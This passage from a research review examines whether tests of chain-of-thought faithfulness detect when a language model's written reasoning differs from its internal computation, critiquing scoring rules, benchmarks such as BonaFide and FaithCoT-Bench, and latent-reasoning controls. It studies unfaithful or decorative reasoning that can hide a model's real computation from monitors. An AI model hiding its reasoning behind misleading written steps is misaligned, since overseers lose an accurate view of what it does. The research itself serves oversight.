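Zaman and Srivastava wrote the explanations to match the edits, because the models' own explanations often failed to reflect them in the analogy and counting tasks. These are the results for tests of chain-of-thought reasoning, with Qwen-2.5-7B first and Gemma-2-9B second:

| Test | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
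|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Filler | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Inserted mistake | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrase | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |

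The filler test did best overall, scoring significantly above 0.5 for both models on every task. Zaman and Srivastava report that no other test significantly exceeded 0.5 on the multi-hop task. This seems inconsistent with CC-SHAP's score of 0.658 on Gemma for explanations written after the answer, which is higher than filler's 0.585. They may mean that no other test significantly exceeded 0.5 for both models.

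The analogy results are the least trustworthy. CC-SHAP rated the faithful explanation higher 94 per cent of the time for Gemma but only 32 per cent for Qwen. All the faithful explanations follow one template ("Paris is a city in France, as Athens is a city in Greece") and all the unfaithful ones follow another, which mentions capitals. A test that rates one wording higher would score close to 100 or 0 per cent without detecting faithfulness.

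### What the scoring rule changes

The first version of the paper used the same design but reached a more pessimistic conclusion. On fact checking, the filler test scored 0.824 for one of the two models and 0.280 for the other. The paraphrase test beat chance in five of eight measurements, and no test beat chance significantly on multi-hop reasoning. In the revised version, the filler test scores above 0.8 for both models on fact checking, and the paraphrase test ranks last among the chain-of-thought tests. Two changes in scoring probably account for much of the difference.

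One change is in how ties are counted. If *w* is the share of pairs in which the test scores the faithful explanation higher and *t* is the share in which it scores both the same, the first version used D = *w* and the revised version uses D = *w* + *t*/2. The difference is large for binary tests, which record only whether the answer changed. If a fair coin toss decided the result for each explanation, the faithful one would score higher in a quarter of pairs, lower in a quarter and the same in half. That gives D = 0.25 under the old rule, so 0.5 was the wrong baseline for binary tests. A test that always tied would get 0. Simulatability, a binary test of whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer, scored between 0.000 and 0.083 in one set of runs in the first version. With ties counted as half, its scores are between 0.499 and 0.512, which shows more clearly that it can't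 distinguish the explanations.

The other change is that the revised version keeps the sign of a change in probability, where the first used only its size. Suppose the model has learned that Berlin is the capital of France, and the probability of "No" varies as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Text before the answer | Probability of "No" | Size of the change from filler | Signed change |
|---|---|---|---|
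| "Berlin is the capital of France" | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| "London is the capital of France" | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Filler | 0.80 | | |

The test scores the false explanation about London higher than the explanation about Berlin when it measures only the size of the effect, because the contradiction affected the model more. Including the sign of the effect reverses the ranking.

The same arithmetic explains why filler does so well. The row of dots is almost the same whichever explanation it replaces, so its probability cancels out when the benchmark compares the two scores:

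(0.95 − 0.80) − (0.55 − 0.80) = 0.95 − 0.55.

The test therefore gives the better score to whichever explanation makes the model surer of its answer, regardless of the dots. Zaman and Srivastava found that the choice of filler character made little difference. Replacing the whole explanation with one short piece of filler, which makes the cancellation exact, raised the scores on every task except object counting, where they stayed about the same.

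The benchmark compares an accurate explanation with a false one, so if the model can answer without the explanation, both scores fall equally and the preference doesn't change. In ordinary use, a researcher has only one chain of thought and no false one to compare it with. If the model can answer an easy question equally well when dots replace the chain, even a perfectly accurate chain scores near zero. Filler's good benchmark results therefore don't answer the objection that the model may have recomputed the missing step.

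They also depend on access to probabilities. When Zaman and Srivastava counted only changed answers on Qwen, filler scored 0.500 on fact checking instead of 0.828, and between 0.444 and 0.500 on the other tasks. Many of the text-edit studies also count only changed answers.

The original truncation test keeps the first third of the explanation's characters, which would reduce "Berlin is the capital of France" to "Berlin is". A model may react to the broken sentence instead of the missing content. When the researchers cut at more natural places, the difference between the two models shrank on every task except analogy.

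### Knowledge in the prompt and in the parameters

In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava changed the models' knowledge by in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt and tells the model to use it. This leaves the parameters unchanged, so the copy edited to treat Berlin as the capital still stores whatever it learned about Paris in training. The sentence about Berlin also stays in the prompt while the test removes or corrupts the explanation, so the model can keep answering "No" by taking the fact from the prompt again. The benchmark can therefore show whether a test favours explanations that agree with the prompt, but not whether it favours ones that agree with the parameters.

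The edits also have to work for the labels to be right. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a text higher probability. The faithful explanation had the lower perplexity in nearly all fact-checking pairs, but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs. They suspect that the analogy edits failed because those edits contradict facts as familiar as the capital of France. Even success on this check is weak evidence of a changed belief, since a sentence repeated from the prompt would have low perplexity anyway.

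For comparison, they edited Qwen's parameters with MEMIT, a method that finds the layers where a fact is stored and alters them. MEMIT needs each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, so they left out the multi-hop task. By the perplexity check, its edits worked better than in-context ones for analogies and object counting, but for fact checking the success rate fell by nearly half.

The tests' scores under the two methods differed significantly only on fact checking. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the choice of method has little effect overall, which is too reassuring. With in-context edits, filler and truncation did best on fact checking, but many of the parameter edits failed on that task, so a low score there could result from a weak test or from wrong labels. On the other two tasks, most of Qwen's scores were not far above 0.5, so there was little room for a change of method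 to show an effect.

Successful parameter edits would provide better but incomplete labels. They would show that the model holds the belief stated in the explanation, but an explanation is faithful only if the model used that belief to reach its answer. For example, a model that answered "No" to every question about capitals could hold the edited belief about Berlin without using it.

### Labelled benchmarks from 2026

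Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had experts label individual chains as faithful or unfaithful. The table shows how well four tests matched the labels on logic questions. Scores are Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100, so 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted mistake | 12.3 | 21.6 | 29.6 | 6.1 |
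| Removed steps | −7.6 | −5.6 | 15.2 | −3.1 |
| Truncation | −10.7 | −14.6 | 2.3 | 12.5 |
| Paraphrase | 4.6 | 10.8 | 26.0 | 4.4 |

Random guessing scored −15.3 for Llama in *FaithCoT-Bench*, so differences of 10 or 15 points may be noise. Only a few results, such as GPT-4o's 29.6 for inserted mistakes, suggest real, though modest, agreement with the experts.

The labels are also a problem, because experts may have partly judged whether a chain was plausible instead of whether it was faithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) found that 69 per cent of the chains labelled unfaithful ended in a wrong answer. Using only whether the answer was wrong to identify unfaithful chains gave an AUROC of 0.696 (0.5 is guessing), which equalled or beat every purpose-built test. A language model that read the chains did better, at 0.782. If the labels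 partly reflect plausibility, that could explain why the model, which also judged the chains by reading them, agreed with the experts best.

Angdembay and colleagues then separated the chains by whether the answer was right. The tests did somewhat better than chance on correct answers (AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67) but did not detectably beat chance on incorrect ones. The correct answers matter more for hidden reasoning, because a model that silently recomputes a step usually gets the answer right.

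In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) built tasks in which the model's output reveals some of the intermediate computations that must have produced it. They then labelled each step and each chain with an automatic procedure, without human judgement. As a hypothetical example, suppose a problem uses random numbers and the only practical way to reach the final total is through a particular subtotal. A correct total then shows that the model worked out the subtotal, whatever it wrote in its chain of thought.

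Their benchmark, BonaFide, contains 3,066 labelled chains from 10 models on 13 tasks. Most of the tests they tried performed close to chance, and performance was worse on longer chains. The best test for whole chains reached an AUROC of 0.70, and a different test was best for single steps, at 0.59. Neither kept its advantage in other settings, and both needed a lot of computation. These results count against the tests more than the comparison with expert labels does, because BonaFide's labels don't depend on how convincing the text is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that reviews both benchmarks, cautions that their labels are tied to particular tasks and constructions.

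### A benchmark for recomputed steps

BonaFide's labels identify which computations took place. Testing for latent reconstruction also requires knowing whether the model did them in writing or in its activations, both before and after the edit. A model could give the same total wherever it calculated the subtotal.

Causal diagnosticity keeps the model fixed and varies the explanation. To detect reconstruction, a benchmark would do better to keep the explanation fixed and vary the model. Recall Model X, which looks up the temple's country and then the currency, and Model Z, which associates the temple directly with the riel. If both write the same steps, a good test should score them higher for X:

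D = P[F(*ε*, X) > F(*ε*, Z)] + ½ P[F(*ε*, X) = F(*ε*, Z)].

A researcher could try to build such a pair by training two copies of a model on invented temples. One copy would learn only which country each temple is in, and the other only which currency visitors pay with there. Both may still answer "riel" after the written steps are removed, so a test that counts changed answers would give the two copies the same result on nearly every pair and score about 0.5. The benchmark would also need cases like Model Y, which finds the country in the remaining text, and cases in which the model can't recover the step.

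The researcher would need to check the labels, because the second copy might infer Cambodia from the riel and start using Cambodia in its reasoning. The researcher could alter the parameters so that both copies treat the baht as Cambodia's currency, then see whether only the first copy changes its answer. But then the researcher couldn't use the benchmark to fairly evaluate a test that relies on the same kind of parameter change, because the labels would have been checked with that method.

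Researchers have more control over very small networks. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic problems with one intermediate step, with varying amounts of noise in the training data. When the written steps contained little noise, the networks learned to use them. Above a critical noise level, they learned to skip the step, and editing it barely changed their answers. Researchers could therefore adjust the noise to produce networks that do or don't depend on a written step.

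However, the paper identifies skipping partly by editing the reasoning and checking how the answer changes, so using these networks to validate editing tests would be circular without separate evidence from their activations. A network that skips a step may also have learned a shortcut that never computes the intermediate value, which would make it a case of Z, not X.

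## Which controls let text edits detect latent reasoning

A model can work out a deleted step again internally, so a researcher could treat an answer that stays the same after the deletion as evidence of latent reasoning. If nothing in the context supplied the missing step and the model had not memorised the answer, it must have made the inference in its activations. Those two conditions are hard to establish.

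### Cutting chains short in eleven languages

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, treat early correct answers as a sign of latent reasoning. They gave three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models 250 school word problems and 60 competition problems from AIME, each in 11 languages. They cut every chain of thought at regular intervals, ended the model's thinking at each cut and immediately asked for the number, sampling ten answers per question.

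If the shortened chain already states the answer, the model can simply copy it. The researchers therefore checked whether the correct answer appeared in the text that remained. Let *r* be the share of the chain that the model receives and *a*(*r*) the share of problems it then answers correctly. Let *g*(*r*) be the share of those correct cases in which the text already contains the answer. Their Latent Reasoning Score (LRS) is

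LRS = ∫₀¹ *a*(*r*)(1 − *g*(*r*)) d*r*.

It averages, over all cutting points, how often the model is right before its text states the answer.

| Model size | Word problems, English | Word problems, Swahili | AIME, English | AIME, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 14 billion | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 32 billion | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning is strong in languages with plenty of training text, weaker in Swahili and Telugu, and largely undetectable on hard problems. But a low score in Swahili could also mean that the model misunderstood the question, since a model that fails even with its full chain cannot score well. Dividing the score by the model's accuracy with its full chain would partly correct for this.

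The score also counts answers that depended heavily on the text. Suppose a cut in the duck problem leaves "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" and the model answers $18. The text does not contain 18, so the case counts as latent reasoning, even though the model only had to do the final multiplication internally.

In an invented example, accuracy is 0.2 with no text, 0.6 with half the chain and 0.9 with all of it, while *g* is 0, 0.2 and 1 at those points. With straight lines between the points, the score is 0.29. If accuracy had stayed at 0.2 throughout, the score would have been 0.13, so more than half of the 0.29 comes from answers the model could give only after reading some of its own reasoning.

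In the experiment, when the model gave a single answer without written reasoning, it was right about 20 per cent of the time on the word problems in English, French and Chinese. The researchers therefore go too far, for most of these problems, when they claim that the written chain mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed.

A low score doesn't show that latent reasoning is absent either. Nemotron-32B, which Liu and colleagues describe as trained by reinforcement learning, scored only 0.11 on the English word problems, although it was more accurate on shortened chains than the distilled model of the same size. It often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its steps, and nothing after that point counts toward the score. A model that could solve every problem without written steps, but opened each chain with the answer, would score close to zero.

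### Have the models memorised the answers?

To test for memorisation, Liu and colleagues changed one number in each word problem that a model had answered correctly without reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. The change was meant to make the old answer wrong. The 32-billion-parameter model still gave the old answer, without reasoning, on 32 per cent of the English problems and 37 per cent of the Swahili ones. When it could reason first, these figures fell to 20 and 22 per cent. About a tenth of the changes did not alter the correct answer, so the figures somewhat overstate memorisation.

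The researchers also reworded the original problems but kept the numbers. The same model solved 81 per cent of the reworded English problems without reasoning, again in at least one of ten attempts. They infer from the two checks that the models mostly recompute their answers, with some memorisation.

The first check supports only half of this. It measures how often a model returns to the old answer, but not how often it reaches the new correct one. A model that was guessing would also abandon the old answer. Scoring the replies against the new correct answers would test directly whether the model recomputes the answer.

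The second check can't exclude memory, because a model could recognise a familiar problem from its numbers. But the failures after rewording don't prove that the model depended on the original wording. If a model answers a question correctly 10 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Some of the selected problems would therefore fail on a second round of attempts even without rewording.

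### Altering the surrounding steps as well

In a post about their work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a step can contribute to an answer. Some steps work as an "and", where the answer depends on both the step and the text before it. Others work as an "or", where either is enough, as when a model checks a result it has already reached. Altering only an "or" step doesn't change the answer, so an ordinary editing test would count the step as unused.

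*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too. To alter a step, the researchers add or subtract up to 3 from its numbers. If the step being tested contains no numbers, they delete it. They then remove all later steps and ask the model for an immediate answer.

Let *y* be the answer after the full chain, *Q* the question, *C* the earlier steps and *s* the step being tested, and let *C*′ and *s*′ be the altered versions. The True-Thinking Score is

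TTS(*s*) = ½ ( |p(*y* | *Q*, *C*, *s*) − p(*y* | *Q*, *C*, *s*′)| + |p(*y* | *Q*, *C*′, *s*) − p(*y* | *Q*, *C*′, *s*′)| ).

The first difference measures whether the step is necessary when its context is sound. The second measures whether it can lead the model to the answer when its context is not. Suppose a model has solved the duck problem and then writes a check, "9 eggs at $2 each is $18". The probability of $18 might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

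| | Check intact | Check altered |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Testing the check alone would give an effect of 0.02. With the earlier steps altered, the effect is 0.60. The score is the average of the two effects, ½(0.02 + 0.60) = 0.31.

Zhao and colleagues applied the score to eleven open models with between 1.5 billion and about a trillion parameters. They call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B met this definition, as did about 35 per cent of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. On AIME problems, the steps of a distilled R1 model with 7 billion parameters scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4 per cent scored above 0.3.

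Many of these low scores may come from asking for the answer so early. Early in a long solution, a model may have almost no chance of answering correctly, whether or not the latest calculation is right. If an error lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.002 to 0.001, the step counts as decorative, even if the finished solution depends on it. This would help explain why later steps scored higher on average. Some late steps also state the answer, which the model can copy.

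The researchers offer pruning as further evidence. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved the accuracy of Nemotron3-Super-120B, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This shows that the score can find text that is unnecessary once the chain is complete. But if the remaining steps contain the results of the removed ones, pruning doesn't show that the model could have reached those results without writing the removed steps. The paper also reports that training a smaller model on pruned chains shortened its reasoning on MATH by 66 per cent, but the paper's figures, 732 tokens before and 488 after, give a reduction of a third.

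Zhao and colleagues tested more directly whether the score corresponds to something inside the network. They averaged the activations at high-scoring steps, subtracted the average at steps that scored zero, and added the difference to the activations at an altered step that the model had ignored. In the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, on AMC competition problems, this made 55 per cent of the correct answers wrong at the most effective layer, compared with 4 per cent for a random direction. Subtracting the difference instead, on problems where an altered step had misled the model, restored 56 per cent of the correct answers, compared with 27 per cent for a random direction. The advantage over a random direction was much smaller for a distilled Llama model on MATH, at 54 against 48 per cent.

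The activations therefore seem to carry some information about whether a model will use a written step, but they don't show what the model computes when it ignores one. All four conditions of the test also keep the question intact, so a model that can solve the problem from the question alone might score near zero on every step.

### Applying the controls to X, Y and Z

Models X, Y and Z each kept 70 of 100 answers after a researcher deleted the sentences that named the country and the currency. X looks up the country internally, Y reads it from the opening remark, and Z associates the landmark directly with its currency. Suppose the researcher runs further tests on each model's 70 unchanged answers. The table gives invented counts of how many still match the original.

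| Test | X | Y | Z | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original deletion | 70 | 70 | 70 | Nothing |
| Direct answer without reasoning | 70 | 4 | 70 | Y from X and Z |
| All text implying the country removed | 70 | 4 | 70 | Y from X and Z |
| Same removal, with 70 invented landmarks | 3 | 3 | 3 | Nothing, but detects leaks |
| Removal repeated 20 times per question (average) | 68 | 5 | 67 | Y from X and Z, with less noise |
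| Direct answer, with the country changed in the activations | 4 | 4 | 68 | X from Z |

The direct-answer control comes first because it takes little compute and removes all the reasoning. It is useful even when truncation appears to leave almost no reasoning. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai and Yan, 2026) measured how much could be cut from the end of a correct chain before the model stopped giving the correct answer. In six of eight combinations of model and mathematics benchmark, the median chain needed only its first step. A direct answer would show whether the model needed that step.

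Researchers have to make the comparison question by question. If a model keeps 70 of 100 answers after a deletion and also gets 70 right when answering directly, the two sets might share as few as 40 questions. For the other 30 answers it kept, something in the remaining text helped.

When Y fails to answer directly, the remaining text must have helped it, but perhaps only by giving it more positions in which to compute, as filler does for some models. The second control therefore replaces the opening remark with text of the same length that is unrelated to the country. If the answer changes, Y probably got the country from the remark.

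Searching for the word "Cambodia" would miss clues such as "Phnom Penh" or "Khmer", which also give the country away. To catch these, the researcher could blank out the landmark's name and ask another model to guess the country from the rest of the prompt. Liu and colleagues used a narrower check that looked only for the final answer. In the duck problem, a researcher can't remove every clue to the missing step, because the question has to contain the numbers 16, 3 and 4. An unchanged answer there may still involve latent reasoning, but the model starts from numbers it can read in the question.

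Researchers can use invented landmarks to test whether an edit removed every clue to the answer. Suppose a chain of thought says that the imaginary Orvane Temple is in Cambodia, and a researcher deletes every sentence that states or implies this. No model can have learned the temple's country in training, so models should do no better than chance at naming the currency used there. If a model does better, the prompt still contains a clue.

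Training a model on which country the invented temple is in, and then asking for the currency, comes closer to separating X from Z. But this changes the model's parameters, and it tests what the model can do with the new temple rather than what it did with Angkor Wat.

Failure is also hard to interpret. The models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* failed only when both facts were invented, so such a failure is weak evidence about how a model reasons with facts it learned in its original training.

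Sampling the answer several times guards against lucky matches. With four options, a model guessing at random will match its original answer a quarter of the time, but five times in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. The researcher has to keep the text fixed and sample only the answer, because a model that can continue the text can write "Cambodia" again.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) uses this design, with cuts that range from no reasoning to the full chain. It picks the earliest cut with the highest accuracy and measures how much accuracy the model loses by continuing to the end. Because the full chain is one of the candidates, the loss can't be negative, and chance alone will tend to make it positive. Sampling new answers at the chosen cut would correct this.

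Detecting small effects takes many samples. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, calculate that, in the worst case, comparing 50 samples with 50 others can reliably detect only a difference of at least about 28 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 392 samples in each group.

X and Z give the same results in the first five tests because, on these questions, they answer the same text in the same way. More samples or more thorough deletions won't change that. Changing the question comes closest to telling them apart without access to the network. If the prompt says that Cambodia has adopted the euro, X should answer "euro" to the question about Angkor Wat, while Z should still answer "riel". But the added sentence might itself cause a model to look up the temple's country when it otherwise wouldn't.

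To find out how a model answers the original question, the researcher has to intervene inside the model. Changing the country in the activations should change X's answer but not Z's. Unlearning the fact that Angkor Wat is in Cambodia should have the same effect, provided that the unlearning damages nothing else.

### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

If the answer stays the same after an edit, the model did not need the edited words, given that question and the remaining text. The words may still have described the computation accurately, since X and Z write the same sentence about Cambodia.

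Du and colleagues studied whether the text of a step shows how much the step affected the outcome. In one solution to a geometry problem, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first sentence did not change the chance that the model would reach its eventual answer, but the second raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent.

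They define a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. Here it means the probability that the model reaches the original final answer when it continues from just after the step, minus the probability that it does so when it continues from just before the step. They estimated each probability from 50 continuations and counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95 per cent confident that it had moved the probability by more than 10 points in either direction.

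The main experiment used 1,800 responses that Qwen3-1.7B gave to mathematics problems with its thinking mode off. Only about 2 per cent of the steps were consequential. Du and colleagues then asked language models to judge each step's importance from the question, the correct answer and the full response. They also trained critics, models that learn from examples to predict importance.

The untrained judges were poor at picking out the consequential steps, and even the best one scored about a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the estimates. The trained critics did much better, but mainly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. In those responses, 55 to 60 per cent of the steps that the critics ranked in the top 0.5 per cent were consequential, close to the achievable 61 per cent. In responses that ended correctly, only 8 to 16 per cent were, against an achievable 72 per cent.

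Du and colleagues acknowledge that the success on wrong answers may be partly superficial, because the consequential step is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to recognise. The result on correct answers fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding that activations were a better guide to a step's importance than Gemini's judgement of the text.

Yet a step can have low "actual importance" in this study even if the model needed it. If Y almost always writes the country at some point, its chance of reaching "riel" is already high before it does so, and the sentence that names the country has an advantage near zero. Y would still fail if it could not write the country. Du and colleagues make the same point with a logical expression, where a step needed for the solution can have no advantage because the model would reliably have produced it anyway.

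This affects their conclusion that turning on the thinking mode of Qwen3-1.7B means more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. They classed a response as "high throughout" if the model was more likely than not to reach the correct answer at every point from the first step on, and thinking mode raised the share of such responses from 24 to 61 per cent. But each probability is the chance that the model reaches the correct answer after writing out the rest of its reasoning. A high value at the start therefore shows that the model will probably solve the problem in writing. Only a direct answer would show that it could solve the problem without writing out its reasoning.
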